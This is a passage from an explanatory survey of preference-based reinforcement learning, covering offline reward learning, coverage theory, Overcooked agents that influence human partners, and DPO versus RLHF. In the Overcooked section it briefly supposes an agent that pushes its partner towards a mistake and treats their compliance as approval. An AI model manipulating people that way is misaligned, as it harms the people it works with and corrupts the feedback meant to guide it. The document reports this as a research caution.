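Collecting labels later may not help if the labels are about old behaviour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues for choosing clips that resemble the current policy's behaviour, because labels on those clips make the reward model more accurate on the behaviour it is currently scoring. In tests by Kharyal and colleagues, a method that chose clips this way scored higher than PEBBLE, which chose them by uncertainty, in three of six tasks and lower in the other three. The two methods may also differ in other ways.

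Repeated rounds of labelling can take a robot well beyond its original behaviour. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to lift a cube higher on its way to a plate. They collected 50 attempts, trained the policy to favour the preferred ones, and repeated this twice with new attempts. After 150 labelled attempts, the average maximum height rose from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres. They argue that one round could not have taught this directly, because the first batch is unlikely to include behaviour that the original policy almost never produces.

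They did not test a reward model trained on only the first 50 lifts. It might have worked, because a model that learned from low lifts that higher is better could apply the same rule to lifts it had never seen. The car could work out the value of route C from its share of back streets in a similar way. Generalizing is harder in Pong, because scoring is a different kind of event from losing a point, and a model can't learn how much scoring is worth from lost points alone.

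## Simulated control and Overcooked: fixed data that yielded new behaviour

The early labels in Pong failed because they covered only an agent that could barely play. An agent can learn much more from more varied recordings, including behaviour that no single recording shows from start to finish. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) proposed learning both the reward and the policy from a stored dataset, so the agent never has to try anything out while it learns. A fuller account, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), adds a small test with people.

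### An orbit that no recording contained

The method starts with unlabelled trajectories, which can come from other tasks or from an agent acting at random. A person compares a few pairs of short clips, and the answers are used to train seven reward models, each with a different random starting point. Their predictions tend to agree where the answers determine the reward and differ elsewhere, so together the models serve as a rough probability distribution over reward functions.

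The next question is a pair of clips on which the models disagree, as in the system of Christiano and colleagues, but here the clips come from the store. If a share p of the models predicts that the person will prefer the first clip, the disagreement is p(1 - p). If seven models split four to three, the disagreement is 4/7 × 3/7, or about 0.24, and if they all agree, it is 0. After several rounds, the learned reward scores every step in the store, and an offline reinforcement learning method trains a policy on the scored recordings.

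Each answer affects which recorded clips the person is asked about next, but it can't change what happens in them.

In the best-known demonstration, the recordings showed a simulated robot travelling between random points in an open room. One of the researchers compared clips and preferred those with counter-clockwise movement. The policy trained on these preferences circled the room repeatedly, although no clip contained a complete circuit. Other preferences over the same recordings produced policies that traced a "Z" or a figure 2, or stayed near the top of the room. In a maze, a robot learned from 25 chosen comparisons to take a longer route to its goal to avoid a forbidden area.

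Shin and colleagues also recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole hinged to it and trained three policies from them. The table shows how many of a run's 200 steps displayed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steps in the random recordings | Steps after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

All three behaviours already occurred in the recordings in short stretches. The policies learned to keep them going.

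Most of the other tests used preferences from a program, but a pilot study used six people. Each compared 100 random pairs of clips from a maze, and the researchers trained policies on 15 of those answers. The policies scored 117 on average when the system chose the 15 by disagreement, and 120 when the 15 were chosen at random. A policy trained on the true reward scored 135, and a reward of zero everywhere gave about 35. All six people also managed to teach the orbit.

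The models trained too slowly to choose questions while a person waited, so everyone answered their 100 questions before the selection began. The random selections therefore tested learning from data in which both the clips and the questions were fixed, and they did well. The maze is a simple task, with four numbers describing each situation, and only six people took part. Still, 15 comparisons from one person were enough to reach most of the performance that the true reward would have given.

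### How recorded pieces combine

The orbit is possible because a policy chooses its action from the current situation, whichever recording that situation came from. Suppose one recording shows the robot crossing the top of the room from right to left, and another shows it going down the left side. A policy that has learned to go left from the top right corner and down from the top left corner will do one after the other. Two more recordings, of the robot going right along the bottom and up the right side, complete the circuit.

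The learned reward determines which pieces the policy uses. Shin and colleagues mainly used advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions but weights each one by exp(advantage / β), where β controls how selective the copying is. With β at 1, an action with an advantage of +1 has a weight of 2.72 and one with an advantage of -1 has a weight of 0.37, so the policy copies the first about seven times as strongly. In a room where the robot had wandered in every direction, this weighting picks out the counter-clockwise moves.

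Other offline methods estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation from wherever it leads, even if that continuation comes from a different recording. A dull stretch of road can then get a high value because it leads to a lovely drive, even if no recorded driver took both.

The recordings must contain each part of a new behaviour, but not the complete behaviour. Suppose the recorded robot turned correctly at each of the room's four corners half the time, independently. A policy that always turns correctly has a coverage ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2 at each corner. The ratio is 2⁴ = 16 for the complete circuit and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for a route with ten such choices. A dataset can easily include every turn in that longer route many times without including the route itself.

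The pieces also have to connect. If one recorded drive ends on the north side of a river and the next begins on the south side, the car can't combine them without a recording of a drive across the bridge.

### Datasets on which almost any reward works

A good policy does not prove that the learner worked out what the person wanted. Before testing their method, Shin and colleagues took standard datasets for offline learning and replaced the true rewards with zero, or with the dataset's average reward at every step. On many of the datasets, policies trained this way did about as well as those trained on the true rewards. A simulated two-legged runner trained on medium-quality recordings scored 4,096 with the true reward, 3,984 with the average and 3,898 with zero.

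Advantage-weighted regression shows how this can happen. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero, so every recorded action has a weight of exp(0) = 1. The method then copies the recordings, which works well if they show an expert.

Copying can't explain all such results, because policies trained on wrong rewards sometimes do better than the recordings. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found this even when they reversed the sign of every reward. (This is a different Li from the one in the Mario study.) Their explanation is that offline methods are usually pessimistic, meaning they give low values to behaviour that might lead outside the recordings, and that researchers tend to stop recording when something goes wrong. A policy that stays within the recordings for as long as possible will therefore often be a good one.

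A small grid containing a key and some lava illustrates this. Recordings end early if the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The learner treats the unknown future after a recording stops as the worst possible outcome, so it heads for the key. It did so even when the rewards were zero, random or reversed, while a policy that only copied the recordings failed.

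A reward model could thus be completely wrong and still appear to work on such a dataset. Shin and colleagues therefore kept only the tasks on which uninformative rewards lowered performance by at least 20% of the gap between the true reward and the worst alternative (the 2021 version used 25%). Both mazes qualified, at over 85%. The tasks that qualify tend to have recordings of random behaviour or of an agent pursuing many different goals.

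Those are also the recordings most likely to contain the pieces of a new behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that wide coverage raises the best performance a learner can reach with the right reward, but can also make the learner more sensitive to a wrong one. For example, a car trained only on recordings of careful commutes will drive carefully almost whatever the reward model predicts, while a car trained on recordings of every possible turn can put together the passenger's ideal route, or a terrible one if the reward model is wrong about what the passenger wants.

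### What coverage guarantees

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how well a learner can do with fixed comparisons. Their method begins by finding the reward function that best explains the answers. It also keeps every other candidate that explains them nearly as well. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

learned policy = the π that maximises the minimum, over the remaining reward functions r, of [J(π, r) - J(reference, r)]

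J(π, r) is the average reward that policy π would earn if r were the true reward function. The reference is usually the behaviour in one half of each recorded pair. The method subtracts the reference's reward because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

In the earlier passenger example, route A is worth 2, route B is worth 1, and the unrecorded route C is worth -5 under one remaining candidate and +5 under another. With B as the reference, the policies compare as follows.

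| The car always takes | Gain over B if C is worth -5 | Gain over B if C is worth +5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | -6 | +4 | -6 |

The pessimistic car takes A, which protects it from over-optimisation but means that it misses C even if C is worth +5.

The main theorem compares the learned policy with any target policy one cares to name. With probability at least 1 - δ,

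J(target) - J(learned) ≤ √( c × C² × κ² × log(M / δ) / N )

Here N is the number of labelled comparisons, M measures how many meaningfully different reward functions the learner has to choose among, and c is a constant. C is the concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the data cover the target policy. If C is finite, the learner can get as close to the target as one likes, given enough comparisons. The target can be the best possible policy, and the data need not cover any other policy. If C doubles, the learner needs four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

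The remaining term, κ, depends on how far apart the rewards of two trajectories can be. If a passenger always picks one route over another, we learn that the chosen route is better, but not by how much. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, κ is about 5 if the rewards can differ by at most 1 point and about 150 if they can differ by 5. The same guarantee then takes nearly 900 times as many comparisons, which suggests that the bound is more useful for showing which factors matter than for planning a study.

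The concentrability coefficient compares two errors for each candidate reward function. One is its error about how much better the target is than the reference. The other is its typical error about the recorded pairs:

C = the largest value, over candidates r, of (average error on target against reference) / (root-mean-square error on recorded pairs)

Zhan and colleagues set C to zero if this comes out negative. A large C means some candidate could look right on all the recordings and still be badly wrong about the target.

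If the unrecorded route, C, can have any value, the coefficient for a car that takes it is infinite. A candidate can be exactly right about A and B and still be wrong about C by 10 points, so the coefficient divides 10 by zero. But suppose again that the reward changes in proportion to the share of back streets, which is 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. A candidate that is wrong by e about the effect of back streets is then wrong by 0.5e about both the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C. The coefficient is 1, so the data cover C even though nobody has driven it.

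This depends on the theorem's assumption that the true reward function is among the candidates. If the unrecorded route passes a school at drop-off time and no candidate accounts for schools, the guarantee doesn't apply. The exact method is also too slow to run on most problems, although Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical approximation.

#### When covering every piece is not enough

The theorem assumes that the learner knows where each action leads. Zhan and colleagues extend it to learners that must learn this from the recordings, which only need to cover each step for that purpose. But they prove that when people compare whole trajectories to express preferences, covering each step can still leave the learner with a large error, however many comparisons it collects.

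For example, suppose the first half of a drive is on either the motorway or back streets, and the second half goes either through town or along the river. All the recorded drives are either motorway then town, or back streets then river. Each of the four options appears in 50% of the recorded drives, so the coverage ratio for each step is only 2.

Suppose the passenger is indifferent between the two recorded drives. They may like the motorway and the river, at 1 point each, and get nothing from the other halves, or they may like the back streets and the town, with the same points. Both recorded drives are worth 1 point either way, so the passenger's answers will be the same. But combining the motorway with the river gives 2 points in the first case and 0 in the second, and more comparisons of the same two drives would not help the car choose.

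Asking the passenger to compare only the first halves would settle it. The short clips that Shin and colleagues used have this advantage as well as being convenient. If the recordings contain the pieces of a new behaviour, people should ideally judge those pieces individually. Otherwise, the recordings need to combine the pieces in enough different ways that each piece's effect can be worked out from judgements of the whole.

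### Choosing what to ask

Choosing questions by how much reward models disagree is reasonable, but it can waste questions. Suppose two side streets both lead to a dead end, and the models' predictions differ widely on how much the passenger would enjoy each one. Asking the passenger to compare them would give information about the side streets but wouldn't help with the commute, because the car shouldn't take either.

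Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose questions by disagreement about value instead, which includes everything that follows from a situation. Each reward model gets its own value estimates, and the system looks for the pair of clips that maximises

| (V₁(clip 1) - V₂(clip 1)) - (V₁(clip 2) - V₂(clip 2)) |

where V₁ and V₂ are two of the value estimates. If the first estimate gives the clips 8 and 3 and the second gives them 2 and 6, the result is (8 - 2) - (3 - 6) = 9. The first prefers clip 1 by 5 points and the second prefers clip 2 by 4, so the person's answer will count strongly against one of them. To limit over-optimisation, the method also gives less weight to future rewards wherever the value estimates vary most.

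With ten questions per task on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the method scored over 65 on average, compared with 57 for the next best alternative and 30 for the method of Shin and colleagues. How the questions were chosen made a large difference on some tasks. On a peg-insertion task, choosing by value gave a score of 79, while choosing by reward gave about 10, no better than choosing at random. On a reaching task, the scores were 88 and 87.

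Yang and colleagues also tried uninformative rewards on seven tasks. In one pushing task, a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5 and the learned reward scored 59.1, so that task is almost useless for testing reward learning. Pushing a coffee cup is a better test, because the zero reward scored about 8 and the learned reward about 59.

These results are weaker evidence of new behaviour than the orbit. In each dataset, 5% of the recordings came from a program written to do the task, with some noise added, so the learner had fairly competent examples available, though it had to work out which ones to follow.

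In a further test on five Atari games, fifteen people with gaming experience each answered 50 preference questions per game. In Pong, the policy averaged 17.8 points out of a maximum of 21, while the methods it was compared with averaged between 8.5 and 15.3. All of them therefore won more points than they lost on average, unlike the 2017 agent that learned from early labels and sometimes never scored. The stored recordings presumably included some scoring, which probably matters more here than how the system chose its questions.

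Good questions can't make up for missing recordings. Yang and colleagues prove a bound for questions drawn only from a stored dataset, and one of its terms depends on how well the recordings cover the situations that the best policy would reach. That term shrinks with more recordings but not with more questions.

#### Questions about behaviour that never happened

A system can also ask about trajectories that it has only simulated. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) use the recordings to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. They then find policies that might be the best given the answers so far, simulate what those policies would do, and ask a person to compare the results. The person judges behaviour close to what the new policy would produce, without the agent acting in the real environment. For example,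 a doctor could compare two simulated courses of treatment that no patient has received.

The table shows how many questions each approach needed, on average, to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Task | Stored clips, chosen by disagreement | Simulated clips | New clips from the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small constructed problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
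| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Two-legged runner | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Treating sepsis | 642 | 225 | 75 |

(The "real environment" was itself a simulation, but the learner had access to it only in the last column.)

New clips needed the fewest questions or tied for the fewest, and their advantage was largest for sepsis, the medical task. Some of that advantage comes from learning where actions lead rather than from people's reactions. An agent that can act learns this directly, while the other two have to rely on the recordings. If an experiment shows that live learning is more efficient, the result may therefore reflect better knowledge of the world as well as of the person.

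Pace and colleagues found that worse recordings generally required more questions. The exception was a dataset that showed only the best policy. Its recordings varied too little for comparisons to reveal much, since a person who sees only excellent drives has few chances to show what they dislike.

### Influencing a partner in Overcooked

In all these experiments, the person judges behaviour without taking part in it. An agent that works with someone also has to predict how that person will respond to it, and it's less obvious that old recordings can help with this. Hong, Levine and Dragan (*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) tested whether they can in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players share a kitchen, put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it.

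In 20 of the recorded games, two people played by the usual rules. In five others, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters, without the partner knowing. The researchers then changed the goal. In one kitchen, soup was worth double if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes. The agent had to learn how to get a partner to help, but it didn't have to infer what anyone wanted, because the researchers gave it the new reward directly by rescoring the recorded games.

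In the first kitchen, the agent learned to put a plate on a counter near its partner and walk away. In the researchers' example, the partner then drops an onion, picks up the plate and serves the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that nobody in the recordings had used this strategy. But some players had picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter, and some had picked up plates that happened to be nearby. The agent learned to put a plate down on purpose because a partner tends to pick up a plate left nearby.

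The training method, conservative Q-learning, lowers the value of actions that are rare in the recordings. It also passes value backwards, as described earlier. A delivery by the partner is worth a lot, so a plate in the partner's hands is worth something, and so is a plate within the partner's reach.

Ten people played a total of 30 games with each method's agent in each kitchen. The agent trained by offline reinforcement learning earned more than an agent that copied all the recorded play and another that copied only the ten best games. It also did better than an agent that had practised in a simulator with other artificial players. Its teams earned more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that coordination improved. That comparison is weak evidence on its own, because teams have to cook a soup before they can deliver it, and people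 may have been getting used to the game.

#### Keeping track of the partner's strategy

The same training did much worse when the agent had to keep adjusting to its partner. In two other kitchens, tomato soup was again worth double, and the players could get in each other's way. A partner who didn't know about the bonus might keep using onions. The agent could stand in front of the onions until its partner gave up and fetched tomatoes, but then it needed to stop blocking and cook.

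An ordinary offline policy chooses its actions from the current state of the kitchen alone, so it has to treat a partner standing in the middle of the room the same way whether they are going for onions or tomatoes. Always blocking wastes time on partners who have already changed their minds, but without any blocking the team ends up with onion soup instead of tomato soup.

Hong and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the partner's "latent strategy", meaning whatever hidden plan is currently guiding their moves. A network f reads the agent's recent history h and produces a short list of numbers z, which stands for that strategy. Nobody labels the strategies. The network learns them by making z useful for predicting what happens next:

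maximise: average log d(s′ | s, a, z) - average KL(f(z | h), previous estimate of z)

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the next situation s′ from the current situation s, the agent's action a and the strategy z. The second penalises abrupt changes in the estimated strategy, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In practice, the network took the last four situations as input, summarised them in eight numbers and predicted which of six actions the partner would take. The agent then chose its own action based on the state of the kitchen and the estimated strategy.

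This experiment used recordings of 20 games in each kitchen. One player knew about the tomato bonus, and the other knew only that they were missing some information. This encouraged the informed player to try to influence the other, so the agent had examples of influence to learn from, which it lacked in the plate experiment.

The same ten people tested the agents. The agent with a strategy estimate earned the most, followed by one that received the recent history without a separate estimate. Both did much better than agents trained by plain offline training or copying. The top agent might have earned more simply by cooking better, without influencing its partners, so the researchers also paired every agent with a program that always picked up onions and never changed its behaviour. With this partner, all the agents did about equally well, which is good evidence that the advantage with people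 came from changing what those people did.

Hong and colleagues did not test whether one agent could both discover a new way to influence people and keep adapting it as they changed. They warn that influence is harmful if the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers supplied the goal in these games, but an agent that inferred its goal from its partner's reactions could push that partner towards a mistake and then treat their compliance as approval.

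### Reactions with no recorded counterpart

The plate trick worked because the recordings showed what people do when there is a plate next to them. The recorded games were between two people, so this response also carried over to a new kind of partner, at least in games of 400 steps. But suppose an agent blocks the onions in every game for a week. Its partner might learn to go straight for the tomatoes, find a way round, block the agent in return or stop playing. If the recordings contain nothing like a week of obstruction, recombining parts of them won't show which reaction is most likely. A pessimistic learner would avoid blocking the onions, and any other learner would have to guess how its partner would react.

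The orbit has a similar limit, although it involves no cooperation. The reward model scores a circuit by adding up the scores of its parts, and people had judged only parts. A passenger who enjoys every stretch of a riverside drive may still object to going round three times. Because that objection is to the whole trip, someone would have to show the passenger the new behaviour to discover it.

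## Language models: fixed preference data against the model's own responses

Chatbots also gradually develop behaviour that nobody has judged, because training changes what they write and the stored comparisons cover only their old responses. Developers can keep training on those comparisons, or have the chatbot write new responses and get those compared as well.

In the experiments below, as in the Atari test of early labels, a program with unchanging preferences makes nearly all the comparisons. The results show what a learner gains from labels on its own behaviour, but not how people change when they respond to a system live.

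### Training on stored pairs

For a language model, the prompt is the situation, the response is the trajectory, and the model is the policy, because it gives every possible response a probability. The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adapts the approach of Christiano and colleagues: a reward model learned from comparisons scores the language model's new responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To limit over-optimisation, training also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this training:

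objective = average reward - β × KL(new model, reference model)

The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over responses the new model writes. The number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from a known result about the policy that maximises this objective:

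π(response) = π_ref(response) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

reward = β × log(π(response) / π_ref(response)) + β × log Z

Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. The model's own probabilities can therefore do the job of a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts them until they predict the stored choices, by minimising

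loss = -log σ( β × log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] - β × log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(-z)) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward gap of z.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write responses A and B, and people prefer A 73% of the time, which means a reward gap of one point. If β is 0.1, the log of the new odds is 1 / 0.1 = 10, so the trained model should write A about 22,000 times as often as B. Training therefore turns a moderate preference into a near-certain choice, and even a small error in the reward can change the model's behaviour a lot.

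The model writes no new responses during DPO, so training is simple and takes little compute. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. In their standard procedure, the reference model writes the pairs that people compare, so the data are on-policy when training begins. Developers often reuse public datasets of other models' responses instead. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses, which brings it closer to the data.

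### The same labels used in two ways

RLHF and DPO have the same objective and can start from the same labels. The reward model in RLHF learns preferences only from those labels, so it isn't obvious why using it to score new responses should help.

In 2024, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, by Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested this on four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side chatbot comparisons from Chat Arena. The researchers first trained a large "golden" preference model on the human comparisons. They then used it to relabel all the data and to replace human judgements in the rest of the study.

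The offline method trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then evaluated new responses from the policy while the policy was being trained. Both methods used the same loss function, which is closely related to DPO's. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

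With both methods, the policy's score from the golden model first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, a pattern called over-optimisation. But the online policies were generally better at any given KL divergence, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The difference was smaller for harmlessness and Chat Arena. The researchers then tested five possible explanations for the difference.

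| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stored data cover too few responses | Train offline on everything the online run generated, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena |
| The stored responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are worse at recognising good responses | Compare how well policies recognise good responses with how well they write | Almost no relationship |
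| The loss function contrasts two responses | Just imitate the preferred response in each pair | The gap remained, except on Chat Arena |
| The policies are too small | Train policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The first test, which is the most informative, trains a policy offline on the online run's data. Replaying the data in their original order repeats every update and produces the same policy. Shuffling them randomly keeps every prompt, response and label but loses most of the benefit. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the data did not have to be perfectly on-policy. A pair seems to have helped most when it arrived while the policy was still likely to write similar responses.

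In the third test, offline policies learned to pick the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the stored pairs, while online policies stayed just below 50% yet wrote better responses. All the policies also became less likely to produce the preferred stored responses, the offline policies most of all. The loss function allows this because it depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. Making the preferred response 10 times less likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely has the same effect on the loss as making the preferred one 10 times more likely and leaving the rejected one unchanged.

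Offline training on fixed datasets worked best when the starting model had written at least one response in each pair, or when the responses were close to what it would have written. Tang and colleagues suggest that such data are on-policy at the start of training, so the model can take at least one good step.

### Where the missing probability goes

When DPO makes both stored responses less likely, other responses have to become more likely. Suppose the reference model writes A half the time and B half the time, and people like them equally. A trained model would fit the labels perfectly if it wrote A 25% of the time, B 25% of the time and some unseen response C the other 50%, whether C was excellent or gibberish.

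Song and colleagues proved that DPO can produce a policy with an infinitely bad score on the original objective, even when it has learned the rewards of responses in the data almost exactly. This happens because the KL penalty is infinite if the policy can produce a response that the reference model never would. DPO doesn't prevent this, because it measures the policy's distance from the reference model only on stored responses. To rule it out, the data need what Song and colleagues call global coverage, which means they cover every policy the learner could end up with.

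RLHF needs less coverage from the preference data. Once the model starts to write C, the KL penalty applies to C, even if nobody has labelled it and the reward model scores it wrongly. If the reward model's scores always lie between -R′ and R′, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′ / β, so the data have to cover only policies within that distance.

Many policies can still fall within this limit. If R′ is 1 and β is 0.1, the limit is 20, so the new model's responses can be e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as they were under the reference model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that coverage within the limit can be poor. Their theorem explains why DPO can fail where RLHF doesn't, but it doesn't show that RLHF needs little data.

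To get some of the benefit without a reward model, they developed hybrid preference optimisation, which combines DPO on stored pairs with a KL penalty on new, unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, with GPT-4 as the judge, and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. A smaller model's win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Both models still did worse than with full RLHF. So at least part of the advantage of on-policy responses comes from checking what the model now writes, which requires no new judgements.

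Real language models fall far short of global coverage. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite an earlier training run in which responses became, on average, more than e²⁵ (over 70 billion) times as likely. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two of Google's Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. If developers train the smaller model on the larger one's responses, coverage is extremely poor by this measure.

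Yet DPO on other models' responses often works. The coverage ratios are calculated as if every response were separate, but a language model can generalise from one response to another that says nearly the same thing. So ratios this large are stronger evidence that guarantees will fail than that training will fail.

### The price of poor coverage

Kim and colleagues (not the Kims who wrote the brain-signal studies) analysed how coverage changes during training, whereas most theories treat it as a fixed property of the data. Suppose the starting model produces the best response to a prompt about once in 1,000 attempts. That one example may be enough for a small improvement. If the updated model produces it once in 30 attempts, the next thousand will include about 33 examples. Each batch makes the next one more informative, without any instruction to explore.

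They compare DPO on a single dataset from the starting model with DPO on a new batch from each updated model. Let C measure how badly a policy can cover the target, and let ε be the acceptable error in the learned policy's parameters. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, the number of labelled pairs is roughly

offline: at least C / ε²

on-policy: C × ln(1 / ε)

If C is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, the offline learner needs 1,000 / 0.01 = 100,000 pairs. The on-policy learner needs 1,000 × 2.3, or about 2,300.

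The paper's full on-policy result, however, is the larger of two terms, roughly C × ln(R / ε) and R² / ε², where R limits how far the target can be from the starting policy. In one of the paper's worst cases, C grows like e^R, so a C of 1,000 means that R is about 7. The second term is then the larger, at about 4,800 pairs, which reduces the saving from 43-fold to about 20-fold. For ten times the precision, with ε at 0.01, the offline learner needs 10 million pairs and the on-policy learner about 480,000. The saving is still about 20-fold because both requirements grow as 1/ε², multiplied by C for the offline learner and by R² for the on-policy learner.

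The offline figure is a worst-case bound, and offline learning could need far fewer labels with a more favourable starting policy. The on-policy result assumes that the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with one unchanging reward function. It also assumes that a known, limited set of features describes the responses, that the best policy can be expressed with those features, and that coverage improves fairly smoothly as the learner's policy approaches the best one. Each batch must also be large enough for the starting coverage, so even an on-policy learner needs around C labels before it makes progress.

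#### Better fixed data

A second method from Kim and colleagues gives some reason for optimism about data chosen in advance. Half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a fixed distribution of prompts and responses. They use a technique from the design of experiments to choose the fixed half so that it minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response. For example, someone estimating the slope of a line learns more from measurements at its two ends than from many in the middle.

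With this mixture, the learner reaches its target in two rounds, and the number of labels depends on the number of features instead of C. Developers could prepare the fixed half before training begins, but this would be hard for a chatbot because the method has to solve a design problem over all possible responses to every prompt. The learner also still needs some of its own responses. But the result shows that data fixed in advance can remove the penalty for poor coverage if developers choose them well rather than just storing the starting model's responses.

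#### New responses also brought new labels

The experiments agree with the theory but don't measure how many fewer labels on-policy training needs. In a summarisation test, the on-policy model trained for five rounds, and in each round a reward model labelled new pairs of its summaries for every prompt. The offline model made five passes over the first round's labels. The on-policy model kept improving, while the offline model soon levelled off and then got worse. However, the on-policy model received five times as many labels. A fairer comparison would also have given the offline model five different pairs per prompt, all written by the starting model.

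The difference was modest in a test on general chat. The benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, uses a language model to compare responses with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts the win rate for length. The on-policy model's win rate was 45.4% after three rounds, compared with 41.3% for offline DPO and 32.0% for the starting model.

### What could reconcile the two accounts

The shuffled-data test need not contradict the coverage explanation. Coverage theorems describe what a learner could work out from a dataset if it fitted all of it, in which case the order of the data would make no difference. Tang and colleagues trained their policies with a limited number of small steps, so the results also depended on the order in which the policies saw the pairs.

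The shuffled dataset also fell well short of global coverage. It contained only the responses that one online policy had written as it improved. An offline policy trained on them in a different order could drift towards other responses, and nothing in the data would correct it. The Mario replay had the same weakness, because the new learner was trained on data suited to another learner's mistakes. Covering more of one learner's behaviour may not help another learner much if it starts to behave differently.

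Some of the 2024 results already suggest a compromise. When the policies imitated the preferred responses, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, the shuffled data also closed more of the gap on two of the three tasks. Coverage therefore explains more when the loss function is less likely to push probability towards unseen responses, and perhaps when the model generalises better.

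A direct test would be to train a model with DPO on the shuffled data, adding the unlabelled responses and KL penalty that Song and colleagues used. If that closed the gap, DPO had lacked a check on the model's own drift. If it didn't, the order of the labelled pairs must matter for some other reason.

The best data may also depend on how good the model already is. Sun, Li and colleagues (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, 2025) trained three models with DPO, using either stored responses from other models or responses the model had just written. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and how many percentage points each kind of data added in one round.

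| Model | Starting win rate | Gain from stored responses | Gain from its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr (7 billion) | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 5.8% | +0.2 | -1.6 |

After Zephyr was trained on one round of stored responses, the pattern reversed, and a second round on its own responses added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for more stored responses. Sun and colleagues propose that training has an early stage, when varied data help most, and a later stage, when high-quality data help most. These results can't confirm the stages because the researchers inferred them partly from the same results, but they also developed a measurement to predict which stage a model is in.

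Coverage can explain the same pattern. A weak model rarely writes a good response, so comparing two of its own may only teach it to prefer one bad response to another. Stored responses give it better examples. Once it can write good responses itself, labels on its own responses reveal its remaining mistakes. The Phi-2 figures are too small to be much evidence either way.

Developers can train a model on both fixed preference data and its own responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that keeping a judge available throughout training, whether a person or a reward model, can be expensive. It uses a cheaper compromise, in which the current model writes one batch of responses before training begins or resumes. Once the batch is labelled, developers can mix it with older data.

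### Choosing which responses to compare

On-policy data can only include responses the model is likely to generate, just as the car that never tries route C collects no data about it. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) concludes that methods using on-policy data mostly reshape existing behaviour instead of greatly expanding it.

In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that waiting for good responses to appear by chance wastes labels on difficult tasks. Their method represents each pair of responses as a list of numbers and records which combinations past comparisons have covered. It gives the model a bonus for responses that differ in ways the judge has rarely assessed. The bonus can stop the model from abandoning a kind of response after one or two unlucky comparisons.

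Encouraging a model to try uncertain responses can still fail if the judge compares those responses only with each other. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three responses. A is worth 1, and B and C are worth 0. The learner is unsure how B and C compare with A, so an optimistic method encourages it to write B and C. The judge then compares B with C, so the learner still doesn't know how either compares with A and keeps writing both.

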